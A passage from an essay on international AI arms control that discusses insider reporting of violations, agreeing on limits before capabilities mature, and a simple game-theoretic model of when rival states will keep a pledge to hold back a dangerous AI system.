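Relying on insiders to report violations works least well in countries that restrict their researchers, where an agreement between rivals would need it most. An American researcher who resigns can speak to newspapers and find another job. In 2025 American newspapers reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that disarmament treaties should require every country to give its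 citizens a legal right to report violations to an international body. Governments could add this to an AI agreement without opening any laboratories to inspectors, but a state that planned to cheat would not respect the right. The method also depends on secret projects needing many people, and AI systems that do more of the research could reduce the number who know.

### Acting before the capabilities mature

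*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can design rules. A company's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. If regulation takes years and a new model takes months, governments that wait for proof of a danger will usually act too late. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) likewise recommended laying the groundwork for arms control while many military AI systems did not yet exist.

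Early agreement has other advantages, because no army has yet built its plans around the capability and there is no trained model to hide. Both sides can also be more willing to call off a race when they are unsure who would win.

The drawback is that negotiators have to guess what to ban and how valuable it will become. Governments agreed on the biological weapons ban just before genetic engineering arrived, and Soviet scientists then used the new biology to argue for a larger weapons programme. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest risk lies in the uncertain period before human-level AI or in the race itself.

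A more serious objection is that pledges fail when a lead may be decisive. Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back a dangerous system, and neither can see the other's choice in time to react. Take the outcome in which both develop it as zero. If a state believes that its rival will keep the pledge with probability p, holding back is worth pB − (1 − p)L to it, and developing the system is worth pG. It should therefore hold back only if

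p ≥ L / (L + B − G)

where

- B is what each side gains if both hold back;
- G is what a state gains by developing the system while its rival holds back;
- L is what a state loses by holding back alone.

With invented values of 4 for B, 1 for G and 6 for L, a state needs to be 67 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If L, the loss from holding back alone, is 1, the state needs to be only 25 per cent sure. A larger prize for the winner raises both G and L. If G rises to 3 and L to 12, the state has to be 92 per cent sure, and once G exceeds B, it will not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

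Dodge and Hochberg point out that the United States and China are investing so heavily because they expect AI to make a state much more powerful, which suggests that both governments believe G is large. Anthropic faced a smaller version of the same problem, and dropped its pause because it feared what it would lose by holding back alone.

The objection is weaker if the winner might also lose control of what it builds. That danger lowers G and raises B, because a state that cheats endangers itself as well as its rival. Amodei and other industry leaders called for a slower pace in 2026 partly for this reason. But a government that believes its own engineers can control the system will still expect to gain from winning, and it may be hardest to persuade when it is ahead.
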